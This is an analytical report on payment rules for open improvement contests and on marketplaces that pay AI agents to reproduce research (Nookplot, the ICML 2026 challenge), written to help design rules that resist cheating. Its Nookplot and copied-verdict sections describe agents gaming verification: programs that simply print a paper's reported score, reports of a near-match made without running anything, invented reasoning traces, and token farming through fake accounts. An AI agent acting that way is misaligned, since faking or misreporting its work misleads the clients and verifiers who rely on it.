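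The client publishes a problem, a starting solution, a scoring program and a budget. Any person or agent can submit a changed version. Verifiers score it against the current best, and if it does better, they publish it for everyone to build on. Zanolini and Le call such a contest open if anyone can enter under any number of accounts, every accepted version is public, and nobody rules on what a change is worth or whose work it used. Entrants can then open extra accounts and copy others' work at no cost, and no referee can stop them.

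### Carol and Alice

In the paper's example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4. Alice then raises it from 4 to 14 in two steps of 5. The client could use any of five payment rules:

- Winner-take-all pays $1,000 to whoever made the last improvement.
- Ranked prizes pay $600 and $400 to the two accounts with the largest total gains.
- The raffle divides $600 equally among all accounts that gained at least 3.
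- The step bonus pays $100 per unit of gain plus $50 for each accepted step.
- Per-step pay is $100 per unit of gain and nothing else.

The table gives the payouts for the honest record and after each of three tricks.

| Rule | Honest record | A copier adds 0.01 to Alice's result | Alice submits her two steps from two accounts | Alice cuts one step in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Alice $1,000, Carol $0 | Copier $1,000, Alice $0 | No change | No change |
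| Ranked prizes | Alice $600, Carol $400 | No change | Alice $1,000, Carol $0 | No change |
| Raffle | Alice $300, Carol $300 | No change | Alice $400, Carol $200 | No change |
| Step bonus | Alice $1,100, Carol $450 | Copier $51, others unchanged | No change | Alice $1,150 |
| Per-step pay | Alice $1,000, Carol $400 | Copier $1, others unchanged | No change | No change |

Under ranked prizes, Alice's two accounts each have a gain of 5, so both rank ahead of Carol, whose gain is 4. The only progress any of the tricks adds is the copier's 0.01, but every rule except the last pays for at least one trick.

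### Why per-step pay resists all three

The client fixes a price curve Φ before the contest starts. A step that raises the best score from a to b earns

Φ(b) − Φ(a).

In the example, Φ(x) = $100x. If Alice splits her improvement from 9 to 14 into two submissions, scoring 11 and then 14, she earns Φ(11) − Φ(9) for the first and Φ(14) − Φ(11) for the second. The Φ(11) terms cancel, so the total is still $500. Using a second account doesn't change the total, because the payment depends only on the scores. The copier starts from the public score of 14, so it earns only $1 for raising the score by 0.01, and Alice keeps her $500.

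This protection doesn't depend on detecting Sybil identities, which was very difficult in the ERC-8004 registry. The rule comes from prediction markets. Zanolini and Le credit Abernethy and Frongillo with proposing it for machine-learning contests.

They also prove that, among rules that set a step's pay from its start and end scores alone, only rules of this form work. Let r(a, b) be the pay for a step from a to b, and let m be a score in between. If splitting a step never earns more, r(a, m) + r(m, b) is at most r(a, b). If merging steps never earns more, the sum is at least r(a, b), so the two are equal. Defining Φ(x) as the pay for going from the starting score straight to x then gives r(a, b) = Φ(b) − Φ(a). A rule that paid the square of the gain, for example, would pay 100 for one step of 10 but only 10 for ten steps of 1, so providers would save up their improvements and delay everyone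 else.

The proof assumes that a provider can produce every intermediate score. This is realistic on better.codes, a contest for proving security bounds, because anyone who can prove a strong bound can also submit a weaker one. A proof checker verifies each submission, so the scores contain no noise. One participant made five consecutive improvements of 0.01 bits. A fixed bonus for each improvement would have been paid five times, while payment for measured progress would have totalled the same as for a single improvement of 0.05 bits. The organisers make awards at their discretion and have not committed to a payment rule.

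With exact scores, total pay depends only on the final score. If no score can exceed 20, a client who pays $100 per unit will never pay more than $2,000. If the score has no upper limit, the client needs a price curve that levels off.

The client still has to decide what progress is worth, and that choice can greatly change how the budget is divided. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and August 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 40 seconds. The contest documents no payment rule, so Zanolini and Le calculated what two price curves would have paid for its 91 steps. A fixed price per second saved would have given 85% of the budget to the first ten steps. A price based on the logarithm of the time, which pays the same for every 1% improvement, would have given them 43%. Both curves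 resist all three tricks, so the proofs give the client no basis for choosing between them.

### Luck under noisy scoring

Most experiments don't give the same score twice. To measure the effect, Zanolini and Le repeatedly trained a small language model for five minutes on a desktop computer. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, where fewer is better. (Below, one point means an improvement of a thousandth of a bit per byte.)

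They then renamed one variable in the code, a change that could not help, and compared 20 runs of the renamed version with 20 fresh runs of the original. The renamed version scored better 8 times. A contest that accepted any improvement in a single comparison and paid $100 per point would have paid $8,480 for the renaming. With so few comparisons, the true acceptance rate could be from 19% to 64%, a range that includes the 50% expected in theory for a useless change.

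Luck also inflates the pay for real improvements. A change is more likely to pass the check when its measured gain happens to be too high, so accepted changes look better on average than they are, an effect called the winner's curse. In a simulated series of 200 submissions, the accepted changes had a total measured gain of 6,974 points but a total true gain of 3,194.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found the same kind of gap when language models rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

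Noise also makes splitting profitable again, because each piece gets its own chance of a lucky score. Suppose a change is truly worth 20 points and a single run has a standard deviation of 37.9, the average across the training recipes in the paper. At $100 per point, with one run on each side and no minimum gain, the change earns about $3,290 on average instead of the $2,000 it is worth. If it is split into two pieces of 10 points each, they earn about $5,350 in total on average.

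A stricter check reduces payments for useless changes but can't eliminate them. Zanolini and Le prove that if a rule pays anything for real improvements and never takes money back, its average payment for useless changes is above zero. A useless change can produce any set of scores that a real improvement can, though it is less likely to produce good ones, so the rule will sometimes pay for it too. No negative payments offset these gains. The proof assumes that noise can produce any score, as normally distributed noise can. If luck could never move a score by more than five points, the client could avoid the problem by paying only for larger gains.

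### A fee for each attempt

The client could in principle take money back after a bad measurement, but a provider with free accounts would abandon the account, so the client would need a deposit. In the paper's simulations, a deposit that covered nearly all such losses came to about $3,260 per accepted step, twice what the average step earned. Zanolini and Le therefore charge for each attempt in advance:

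1. The provider pays a fee into the prize pot and submits a change.
2. Verifiers run the change and the current best several times each, and accept the change if the difference in average scores reaches a set margin.
3. They run both versions again and pay for the gain in these fresh runs, or nothing if there is none.

Fresh runs remove the winner's curse because their results played no part in the decision to accept. A useless change can still do well in both rounds, and the fee has to cover what it earns that way on average. That amount is

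b = p₀ · λ · s/√(2π),

where p₀ is the probability that a useless change passes the first round, λ is the price per point, and s is the standard deviation of the difference measured in the second. The last factor, s/√(2π), is the average measured gain of a useless change when negative results count as zero. In the main simulation, with three runs on each side, p₀ was 15.9%, λ was $31.47 and the average lucky gain was 12.3 points, so b came to $61.78. If the same runs decided both acceptance and payment, the fee would have to be $235.99.

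Each simulated contest had a budget of $20,000 and 40 honest submissions from 20 accounts. A cheat added 100 copies of the current best, hoping for lucky scores, and took these amounts on average:

| Rule | Taken by 100 useless submissions |
|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | $20,000 |
| Three ranked prizes | $16,476 |
| Raffle | $11,888 |
| Fixed bonus per step, up to the budget | $11,087 |
| Per-step pay on the runs that decided acceptance | $16,707 |
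| Per-step pay on fresh runs | $6,172 |
| Per-step pay on fresh runs, with the fee | −$5 |

The last figure is more a check of the arithmetic than a test of the idea, because the cheat's submissions were exactly as noisy as the formula assumed and so the fees had to match the expected winnings. When the researchers replaced the normal noise with noise resampled from their training runs, the cheat's winnings from luck ranged from 2% below the fee to 3% above it.

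Honest providers also pay the fee. In the simulation, each spent $123.55 on two submissions and earned $1,005 before fees. The fee would have to be about twice as high to prevent gains from splitting, and either fee is the greatest burden for people with small improvements.

The fee works only if verifiers honestly make fresh runs, errors are independent and normally distributed, and no submission is noisier than the client planned for. The design doesn't enforce the last condition, and the provider writes the code that determines the noise. A provider loses only the fee if the second round goes badly, so a wider spread of scores raises the average payment. When the useless submissions in the simulation were twice as noisy as planned, the cheat made $10,036 after fees. The client could plan for more noise, but allowing for the noisiest recipe in the researchers' own training runs would have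 required a fee of about $422. Two submissions would then cost an honest provider 84% of its average earnings.

The pot can also run out. With exact scores, the payments add up to the value of the total progress, but with noisy measurements of separate steps they may not. In the simulations, the price was set to spend the budget on average, and the pot ended below zero in 35% of contests at the higher noise level and 42% at the lower one. An escrow contract can't pay out more than it holds. It could reduce every payment in proportion, but then someone else's later step, whether real progress or a lucky measurement, could lower what Alice had already earned.

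Verification costs extra too. With three runs on each side in both rounds, an accepted change takes twelve runs and a rejected one takes six, and the paper's model includes no payment for them. Fees paid to verifiers could not also replace the money paid out for lucky results. Fewer runs would take less machine time but be less reliable. Zanolini and Le compared 192 ways of checking submissions at the higher noise level, without a fee. None kept useless changes below 5% of payments while also accepting 80% of real 60-point improvements and using less than an hour of machine time per submission.

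### What the rules would have paid in a real contest

The Quantum Safe Bitcoin challenge (QSB), which ended in October 2026, had $20,000 in prizes for people who sped up a defence against quantum attacks on Bitcoin. The top three participants in the first week and the top three in the following two weeks won ranked prizes, and everyone who had improved the best result by at least 3% shared another $6,000.

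Zanolini and Le applied these rules to the record of one of the contest's two tracks, which has 44 accepted steps by 27 participants, 24 of them eligible for prizes. They treated the recorded speeds as exact. In the second period, the best participant on this track would have won the $6,000 first prize. Submitting the same steps from two accounts would have also won that participant the $3,600 second prize. With three accounts, the gain could have reached $4,167, because the extra accounts would also have collected shares of the common prize.

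Per-step pay would have given nobody a reason to split steps among accounts, since the total would have stayed the same. A copier who added the smallest improvement on record to the final result would have earned $2.48, compared with the full $20,000 under winner-take-all. Per-step pay at a single price would also have spread the money more widely, with 48% going to the top three instead of 67%. But this depends on the price. If the client had kept separate budgets for the two periods, as the organisers did, the money would have been more concentrated than under the actual rules.

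These replays calculate what each rule would have paid for steps people had already made, so they can't show how people would have behaved under a different rule. Some might have held back an improvement, joined a team or not entered. Zanolini and Le don't accuse anyone of using extra accounts. The participant with the hypothetical $9,600 came second in the published ranking, which combined both tracks.

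QSB also scored each submission once and compared it with the stored score of the current best. That stored score may have been high by chance, and each further attempt could replace it with a luckier one. A useless change has a 50% chance of beating an equally useless one in a single comparison, but after ten useless copies have been scored, the next must beat the highest of eleven earlier scores, and its chance falls to one in twelve. An inflated record can also block a small real improvement. Rerunning the current best for every comparison avoids this.

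In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants run the code themselves and submit their own logs. The rules require enough runs to show that the model reaches the standard, but a participant can make extra runs privately and choose which logs to submit. Provider-signed receipts can't prevent this selective reporting either. A submission fee doesn't help because participants can choose their logs before paying it. To prevent selective reporting, the verifiers would have to make the runs themselves.

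### Test data the provider cannot choose

A scorer that always gives the same submission the same result can still reward luck if the provider can influence the test. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a contest to design a smaller quantum circuit for adding points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. Breaking those signatures with a quantum computer would require many such additions. The score is the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation, and lower is better. More than a hundred participants and their AI agents reduced the score by 86% in about eight weeks.

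The scorer tests each circuit on 9,024 inputs. It derives them from a hash of the submitted circuit, because participants could tune their circuits to a fixed public list. But participants can compute the hash before submitting, and they can change it without changing what the circuit does by moving a pair of operations that cancel each other out from one qubit to another. The submission format allows 48 such choices, so the same circuit can be given 2⁴⁸ different lists of inputs.

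A circuit can therefore be wrong on some inputs and still pass. If it fails on a share ε of all inputs, a random list contains no failures with probability

(1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴.

For ε = 0.1%, the provider finds a clean list after about 8,300 attempts on average, working on its own computer and without paying a fee. At 1% the search is hopeless. Trying all 2⁴⁸ variants would typically hide an error rate of up to about 0.37%. The scorer also measures the average number of gates on these inputs, so a different list can improve the score slightly without changing what the circuit computes. Zanolini and Le, citing the contest's account, report that 19 of 400 accepted submissions changed only the test inputs.

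Most of the measured progress was real. Long and colleagues tested 42 accepted circuits on the same 50,000 pseudorandom inputs and found success rates close to 100%. Allowing for the extra attempts needed after a failure hardly changed the scores for single additions. But a full attack would use the circuit about 28 times, and when the researchers estimated the combined effect of the errors, some of the recorded improvements shrank or turned into losses, so a better score on one addition did not always serve the contest's purpose.

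Verifiers should therefore choose the test data after the provider has submitted, using randomness that the provider can't predict or influence. The provider would first commit to its circuit, and a random value published later would determine the inputs. The provider would then have to submit every new attempt to the contest and pay the fee each time. Even at $1 per attempt, hiding an error rate of 0.1% would cost about $8,300 on average. Zanolini and Le recommend this order for ECDSA.Fail, but their proofs don't cover the contest's correctness test, which can pass a faulty circuit by chance.

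In a contest for a better chemistry model, participants can train on the test questions if the client publishes all 1,000. If verifiers draw new questions after each submission, the score becomes noisy. For a model that answers 61% correctly, the standard deviation of the score on 1,000 random questions is about 1.5 percentage points. If the new model and the current best got different sets of questions, a change with no effect would appear to improve the score by at least two points about 18% of the time. Giving both models the same new questions removes much of this noise, because questions that are easy or hard for both no longer affect the comparison.

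### Paying for work that others build on

Paying people only for the points gained when their change is added can undervalue a change that makes later progress possible. Suppose Carol's change gains one point, and three other people then add changes that gain four points each but would have gained only one each without hers. Nine of the twelve later points depend on Carol's change, but at $100 per point, she gets $100 and the others get $400 each.

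The client might ask each provider to name the earlier work it used, and then pay a $50 credit to whoever made that work. Alice could collect the credit herself by submitting from a second account and naming the work from her first. The contest could make this unprofitable by charging the $50 to the account that names someone, but then honest providers would lose money by crediting Carol, so they would name nobody.

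Zanolini and Le prove that when honest and fake credit look the same, a contest can't reward earlier steps for being credited without making honest credit costly or fake credit profitable. Suppose that naming an earlier step changes the pay for that step by x and the pay of the person naming it by y. Honest credit costs that person nothing only if y is at least zero. Fake credit between two accounts with the same owner is unprofitable only if x + y is at most zero. Together, these conditions mean that x can't be positive. If the contest can penalise lies, x can be as large as the expected penalty for hiding a real source plus the expected penalty for naming a false one. If each expected penalty is $20, the credit can be at most $40.

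A royalty avoids relying on claims by measuring how much a later change depends on an earlier one. Verifiers score four versions of the work: with both changes, with each alone, and with neither. If Carol's change alone scores 1, the later change alone scores 1, both together score 5 and the version with neither scores 0, then the interaction is

5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 points.

The owner of the later change pays Carol half the value of this interaction, or $150. With three such changes, she receives $550 in total, and the others keep $250 each.

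The later provider, not the client, must pay the royalty. Otherwise, Alice could split a six-point change into two halves, each worth one point alone, submit them from two accounts and collect a $200 royalty from the client for the four points the halves add only when combined. If one of her accounts has to pay the other, she gains nothing from the split.

Zanolini and Le show that sharing exactly half of every interaction between changes, including negative ones, is the only royalty of this type that providers can't exploit by splitting their changes and timing when they submit the pieces. But when a later change conflicts with an earlier provider's, the earlier provider has to pay half the loss, so she can end up with less because of what someone else did. Ignoring conflicts protects her but makes some of the splitting and timing profitable again.

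A later provider can defeat both versions by including a copy of Carol's code under new names. Removing her original then no longer lowers the score, so the measured dependence on her work is zero. If the royalty includes negative interactions, Carol may even have to pay the copier.

In many projects, verifiers can't remove the earlier change. On better.codes, the researchers tried to rebuild 24 later proofs without the parts an earlier participant had contributed. Twenty-two failed to build and two ran out of time. Where removal works, noise means the measurement takes many runs. For the small language model, detecting an interaction worth 1% of the score would take about 132 training runs. The researchers predicted a clear positive interaction between one pair of changes, but a test with 40 runs gave an estimate of 71 points, with a 95% interval from −14 to 155.

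## Paying agents to reproduce research (Nookplot and the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge)

Paying agents per step requires a problem with a score, but most research ends in a claim, such as that a new training method makes a model better at chemistry. A client who wants to rely on that claim may first pay someone to repeat the experiment. Nookplot, a platform on the blockchain Base, pays agents in tokens for this work. The model-hosting company Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing papers, organised a similar public effort. Agents in that effort test the claims of papers accepted to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and publish a record of what they did.

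### Mining on Nookplot

In its instructions for agents, Nookplot uses the word "mining" for research that it pays for in a token called NOOK. An agent can solve a research challenge and submit a reasoning trace, the written steps that led to its answer. It can also reproduce a machine-learning paper inside Docker, software that packages a program with everything it needs and runs it in isolation. Other agents verify submissions. Agents can stake NOOK to reach one of three tiers, each with its own multiplier for mining.

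A verifier can re-run a paper reproduction. According to Gen Agent Trust Hub, which scans agent software for security risks, a Nookplot command downloads the submitted files and runs them in Docker on the verifier's machine. But a submitter who knows that the paper reports a score of 0.843 could send a program that just prints 0.843. It would give the right output every time, so the verifier also has to read the code and check that it trains and tests a model. If a reasoning trace contains no code, the verifier can only read it, but an agent can write a plausible trace after finding, guessing or copying the answer.

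Re-running also exposes the verifier to strangers' code, which the same scan rates as a high-severity risk. A verifier who approves everything without checking avoids both the computation and this risk. In the verifier's dilemma, the added risk means that cheating must be more common before checking is worthwhile.

The instructions do not give the number of verifiers per submission, the majority required for a verdict or the penalty for a false one. They refer agents to two guides, one on general mining and one on paper reproduction. An agent deciding whether to trust a Nookplot verdict would need to know all three figures and whether the verifiers re-ran the full experiment or a small part of it.

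Nookplot also has ordinary bounties, where a client locks up money and an agent does the job. Nookplot's *System Overview* shows a contract that takes the client's payment in USDC and has functions for submitting and approving work. This is close to the simplest form of ERC-8183, in which the client acts as evaluator. All 15 of the platform's contracts are upgradeable, so clients and providers have to trust whoever controls the upgrades. A server called the gateway passes agents' signed transactions to the blockchain and pays their fees. The overview describes it as a centralised component, although Nookplot advertises that no central server controls identity or data.

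### What a token farmer would need

An agent cannot approve its own bounty submission, but its operator can open a second account almost for free. Pkg Stats' *@nookplot/mcp* reproduces the instructions for the software that connects an agent to the platform. On its first run, the software creates a wallet and registers an identity without a transaction fee, and the new agent receives 38 free credits. Deleting one file and restarting creates another wallet and identity. The gateway accepts five registration attempts per internet address every ten minutes, so one address could register a hundred accounts in a little over three hours.

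Nookplot defends against such accounts with a reputation score. Agents vouch for one another, and the platform ranks them with a modified form of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In standard PageRank with Nookplot's setting, each account passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the accounts it vouches for. The remaining 15% of all scores is split equally among all accounts. The modified PageRank score makes up 70% of an agent's reputation, and the quality of its posts makes up the other 30%.

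*System Overview* claims that fake agents cannot inflate a reputation unless legitimate agents vouch for them. That is not true of textbook PageRank, because each new account gets an equal part of the 15% just for existing. Let b be that part. Suppose a hundred fake accounts vouch only for one agent, and the agent vouches only for them. Its score t then satisfies

t = b + 0.85(100b + 0.85t),

which gives t ≈ 310b. The average account has a score of b/0.15, or about 6.7b, so the agent ranks about 46 times above average without a single outside supporter. Nookplot's modifications might prevent this, for example by giving the 15% only to a list of trusted accounts. But then somebody has to choose the list.

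Cheats also gain by working faster than honest agents. Suppose an agent can write 20 false reproductions in the time an honest agent needs for one job, which pays $10 and costs $8 to do. With no stake at risk, verifiers would have to catch 99% of the fakes to hold the cheat's earnings to the honest agent's $2 profit. If each submission carried its own $20 stake, catching 33% would be enough. If a single $20 stake covered all 20 submissions and verifiers still caught 33%, the cheat would almost certainly lose the stake but still keep about $114. A stake that an agent posts once to reach a tier is closer to this single shared stake, unless the platform limits the number of open submissions or takes more than the stake from a cheat.

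There is little direct evidence that people farm Nookplot. Quicknode's *Agent #35547* profiles a Nookplot agent called TerpOSS, whose own description ends with the words "fast bounty execution, and NOOK farming". In cryptocurrency, "farming" can mean any systematic earning of tokens, so this describes the agent's purpose but does not show that it submitted anything false.

The agent's ratings are more informative about the registry than about the agent. Twelve ratings came from three accounts, but Quicknode counted only two of the ratings. These were a 100 for responding to a liveness check and an 85 from a screening service, which together gave TerpOSS a feedback score of 93. The ten ratings that Quicknode left out all came from one account, and none was above 30. A client who saw only the 93 might think earlier customers had liked the agent's research, but none of the twelve ratings had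 a tag referring to a piece of research.

The bulk registrations that Xiong and colleagues traced to a Nookplot account do not prove farming either. Stronger evidence comes from Steemit, a site that paid people in its own token for posts and votes. Colluding users exploited its rewards and bots manipulated them, according to earlier research that Yang and colleagues review in a paper on token rewards at the social network Farcaster. The value of the payments also depended on the token's price. Nookplot's verifiers have a harder task than Steemit's voters did, because research is harder to judge than a popular post.

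### Logbooks for ICML papers

The ICML challenge relies on published evidence. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers instruct agents to work as follows:

1. The agent reads the paper and identifies its major claims. Each claim gets its own page in a public logbook.
2. It tests its code with a small run on its own machine. If the paper comes without code, the agent has to write its own.
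3. For every claim where a substantial experiment is feasible, it runs at least one on Hugging Face's servers. It records a link to that run, the type of GPU, the settings, the scale compared with the paper's experiment and the result.
4. The logbook software captures the exact command, the scripts, the output, whether the program ended with an error and how long it took.
5. The agent publishes its whole working folder, including data and trained models. It adds a summary that compares the scope, hardware, time and cost of its work with those of a full replication.
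6. A script checks that the logbook follows the template, and the agent publishes it.

An agent that tests only a reduced version has to label the result "toy" and explain what prevented a full test. It can't present the result as a full reproduction. This rule is also useful for a marketplace, because a client can tell a reduced test from a full one before reading the verdict.

This evidence is stronger than a signed score. If outsiders can open the record of a run on Hugging Face's servers, it serves much like a receipt from a tool's owner, because the company holding it has no stake in the paper. Anyone can also repeat the work from the published folder. But the agent's operator owns the logbook and can edit it after publication, and the changes go online at the next synchronisation. To make later edits detectable, the operator would have to publish a hash of the logbook somewhere it could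 not alter.

The script in the last step can check that a claim has a page and that the page has evidence, but not that the evidence supports the verdict. An agent can also add one option to the command to publish a logbook that fails the check. Looking for mistakes is open to anyone but optional, and the guide does not provide for a second agent to re-run the reproduction. It also mentions no deposit or penalty for a wrong verdict.

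Agents also have some freedom to choose which claims they test. A paper may claim that a method is faster, which is easy to confirm, and that it works better on hard problems, which takes weeks of computing to test. An agent that treats only the first as a major claim can publish a logbook in which everything succeeded. A marketplace could avoid this by having the client, or the paper's critics, set the list of claims before anyone starts.

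According to the guide, the goal is to reproduce every paper accepted to the conference. The guide is written for the agents doing the work and doesn't give the number of papers finished, claims tested, successes or failures. One account's Hugging Face page lists at least six logbooks, on subjects from data pricing to time series forecasting. That range is impressive for one account, but it is wide enough that the operator may not be an expert in every field.

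*PaperBench*, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, requires an agent to write all the code needed to reproduce a paper's experiments, given the paper and some clarifications. It also includes submissions that people have already graded, so that developers can compare an automated judge's marks with human ones. A marketplace could test its verifiers in the same way.

### What a failed reproduction shows

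Attempts to reproduce research often fail even when nobody has cheated. According to a figure cited in *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026), more than 70% of researchers have tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. In *PaperBench*, the best agent scored 21.0% and human experts scored 41.4%. The agent score dates from April 2025 and is a poor guide to today's agents, and Vaughan mentions a July 2026 study that challenges the bleak picture. The human score is still a warning, because the experts were working from papers that a leading conference had accepted.

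In work from April 2026, Kohler and colleagues traced most errors to methods that the original papers hadn't fully specified. A paper might give the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model, but leave out that it decreased during training. An agent that keeps the rate constant will get a different score, even if neither side has been dishonest.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Let π be the share of papers with invented results. Let a be the probability that a reproduction of an invented result fails, and h the probability that a reproduction of an honest one fails. After a failure, the probability that the result was invented is

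πa / (πa + (1 − π)h).

Suppose 5% of results are invented, 95% of attempts to reproduce those fail, and half of the attempts to reproduce honest results fail too. A failed attempt then raises the probability that a result was invented from 5% to only 9%. If better descriptions cut the failure rate for honest results to 10%, a failed attempt would raise it to 33%. With the original 50% failure rate, a second failure would raise the probability from 9% to 16% if it were independent of the first. But two agents who read the same vague paragraph will often make the same wrong guess, and the second failure then adds almost no evidence.

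A contract that took the provider's stake after every failed reproduction would drive honest providers away. In the formula from the first section, a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 50% would cost an honest provider an average of $8.89 per job, on a profit of $2. A failure should open an inquiry, and what the inquiry looks for depends on what went wrong:

| What the reproducer finds | Innocent explanation | What would make invention more likely |
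|---|---|---|
| The provider's code does not run | A software package is missing or has changed | The provider cannot run it either |
| The code runs but gives a different score | The seed, the chip or an unrecorded setting differs | The gap remains after the provider supplies every setting |
| Code written from the paper's text gives a different score | The text leaves out a step that matters | No plausible version of the missing step gives the reported score |
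| A small test shows no effect | The effect appears only at full scale | Very little, until someone runs the full experiment |

A result may also fail to reappear because the agent used a different language model from the paper's. The ICML guide lets an agent substitute an open model of a similar class if the paper's contribution does not depend on a particular model and the agent documents the change. This makes it possible to test papers that used expensive closed models. The agent does not have to label such a test "toy", and a reader has to find out from the logbook's details whether the new model explains a failed reproduction.

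A record of the original run could settle some of these cases better than a third or fourth attempt at reproduction. Keita and Homan argue in a position paper that computer-science conferences should require one. Their principle of "experiment nonrepudiation" requires a protocol to tie the numbers in a paper to a computation that actually ran, so that the author cannot later change or deny the record. They object that the present system relies on checklists that authors fill in themselves, voluntary code sharing, and logs that authors control. Such a record would clear an honest author whose paper had left out a setting. Like other receipts, it would not reveal discarded runs unless the protocol recorded the start of every run.

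If a market forgives every mismatch that might come from a missing detail, dishonest providers have a reason to leave details out. When a client orders work, the contract can prevent this by requiring the provider to deliver a runnable package. *PaperBench*, for example, requires a single script at the top level of the submission that reproduces the results. With a rule like that and an agreed software environment, the provider is responsible if the package doesn't run, and nobody has to guess what the report meant. The client can't impose the same rule on old papers, whose authors never agreed to it.

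### When the numbers match

Suppose a provider claims that its training method raised a model's chemistry score from 61% to 74%. It delivers the code, and an agent re-runs everything and also gets 74%. But 400 of the 1,000 test questions were in the training data. The model now answers 93.5% of those 400 correctly and still only 61% of the other 600, so the higher score comes entirely from memorised answers.

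Repeating the run with the same code and data gives 74% every time. Writing new code from the provider's description also gives 74%, because the leaked questions are in the data. The score falls back to 61% only when someone tests the model on new questions. The new questions might also be harder, so the reproducer could check by giving them to the original model. If the original model also scores 61%, the two sets are about equally hard and the claimed improvement is gone.

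A test that shares less with the original experiment gives a client stronger evidence, but its failures are harder to interpret. An exact repeat is easy to judge, but only a test with new code and new questions can reveal a mistake in the measurement. Such a test costs more and can go wrong in more ways. For a $10 experiment, it may make sense to repeat a sample of the original run exactly and spend the rest of the budget on a few dozen new questions.

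The guide for the ICML challenge includes a sample entry in which an agent measures 0.841 where the paper reports 0.843 and calls the difference noise. It may well be noise, but one run does not show how much the score varies, and the guide does not say how large a difference refutes a claim. An agent could call 0.82 a success or a failure depending on which result it favoured. The limit should be set before the run, and choosing it sensibly requires several runs.

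A successful reproduction can also confirm something that nobody doubted. A provider could report that a model trained on ten times as many examples scores higher, and a hundred agents could reproduce the result perfectly, but the reproductions would be worth as little as the original. If a market pays by the number of successful reproductions, agents will look for papers like this because they cost little to reproduce and are almost certain to succeed.

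### Copied verdicts and collusion

A reproducer has an unusual opportunity to cheat because the paper contains the expected answer. An agent that reads 0.843 in a paper can report 0.841 without running anything, and the small difference makes the report more convincing. Later reproducers can also copy from earlier logbooks. Hugging Face designed the logbooks so that the next agent could continue the work, which saves effort but means that a verdict based on an earlier one isn't independent.

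*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) addresses part of this problem. If someone posts a bond to challenge a result, the network gives the task, the result and the challenger's evidence to one or more verifiers. The verifiers commit to their verdicts before revealing them, as OKX's evaluators do.

This hides the verifiers' votes from one another, but the number they are checking is already in the paper, so three lazy verifiers who each commit to "confirmed" will agree without communicating. Requiring them to commit to something the paper does not contain, such as the model's answer to each of the 1,000 questions, would help. An auditor could then re-run a few questions at random and compare the answers using one of the methods described earlier, which would make invented answers much harder to pass off than an invented average.

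For unpublished work, a client could also give some reproducers a report with a result changed from, say, 0.843 to 0.873, much as Truebit plants errors. An honest agent would measure about 0.84 and report the mismatch, while a copier would confirm the false number. The honest agent's work would still test the real claim. With a $10 payment, a job that costs $8 and a $20 stake, the client would have to alter at least 27% of the reports to deter copying, the same threshold as for audits. Nobody appears to have tested this in a market, and it fails for published papers because an agent can look up the true figure.

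Pay can bias the verdict in either direction. If only a successful reproduction is rewarded, agents will copy the paper's reported number. If only a refutation is rewarded, they will make a careless attempt and report failure. Paying equally for both outcomes removes the reason to prefer one verdict, but agents will still be tempted to skip the work. The client has to demand evidence for either verdict, and a claim of failure should include the agent's attempts to fix the problem and the questions it asked the author.

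An author may also arrange a confirmation by paying a reproducer to agree or by running the reproducer's account. Random selection from a pool makes this harder, but only if the record includes every attempt. Suppose an author controls 20% of the pool and needs two confirmations of an invented result. If the market draws exactly two reproducers, the author will control both 4% of the time. If the author can keep ordering reproductions and show only the favourable ones, ten draws will include at least two of the author's accounts 62% of the time. To prevent this, the market would have to publish each order before the work starts and keep it visible even if the reproducer reports a failure or gives up.

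A period for objections gives outsiders a chance to expose such an arrangement. Traxia proposes 14 days for contesting a bounty. That is enough time to re-run a $10 test, but not to find hardware and then train a large model for three weeks. A marketplace could keep the 14-day deadline but require only a bond and a plan by then, with the evidence delivered later. The provider would then wait longer for payment, and the bond would have to be large enough to discourage people from filing plans they do not intend to carry out.

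### Finished code and accepted research

None of these repairs shows a client whether a new piece of research is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

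Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The people judging the agents had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach, but they were also unusually well placed to notice a weak experiment. Clients in a marketplace usually lack the knowledge to do this, which is often why they order the work.

The checks in this section would not have replaced those judges. A sandbox can show that the agent's code runs, a logbook can show which experiments it tried, and a second agent can get the same numbers. An expert may accept all of that and still reject the work because the experiment doesn't answer the question. Expert time costs far more than $10, so a client who needs it would do best to run the cheap checks first and send an expert only the reports that pass. For a small job, the client may have to settle for a narrower question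 whose answer it can judge itself.
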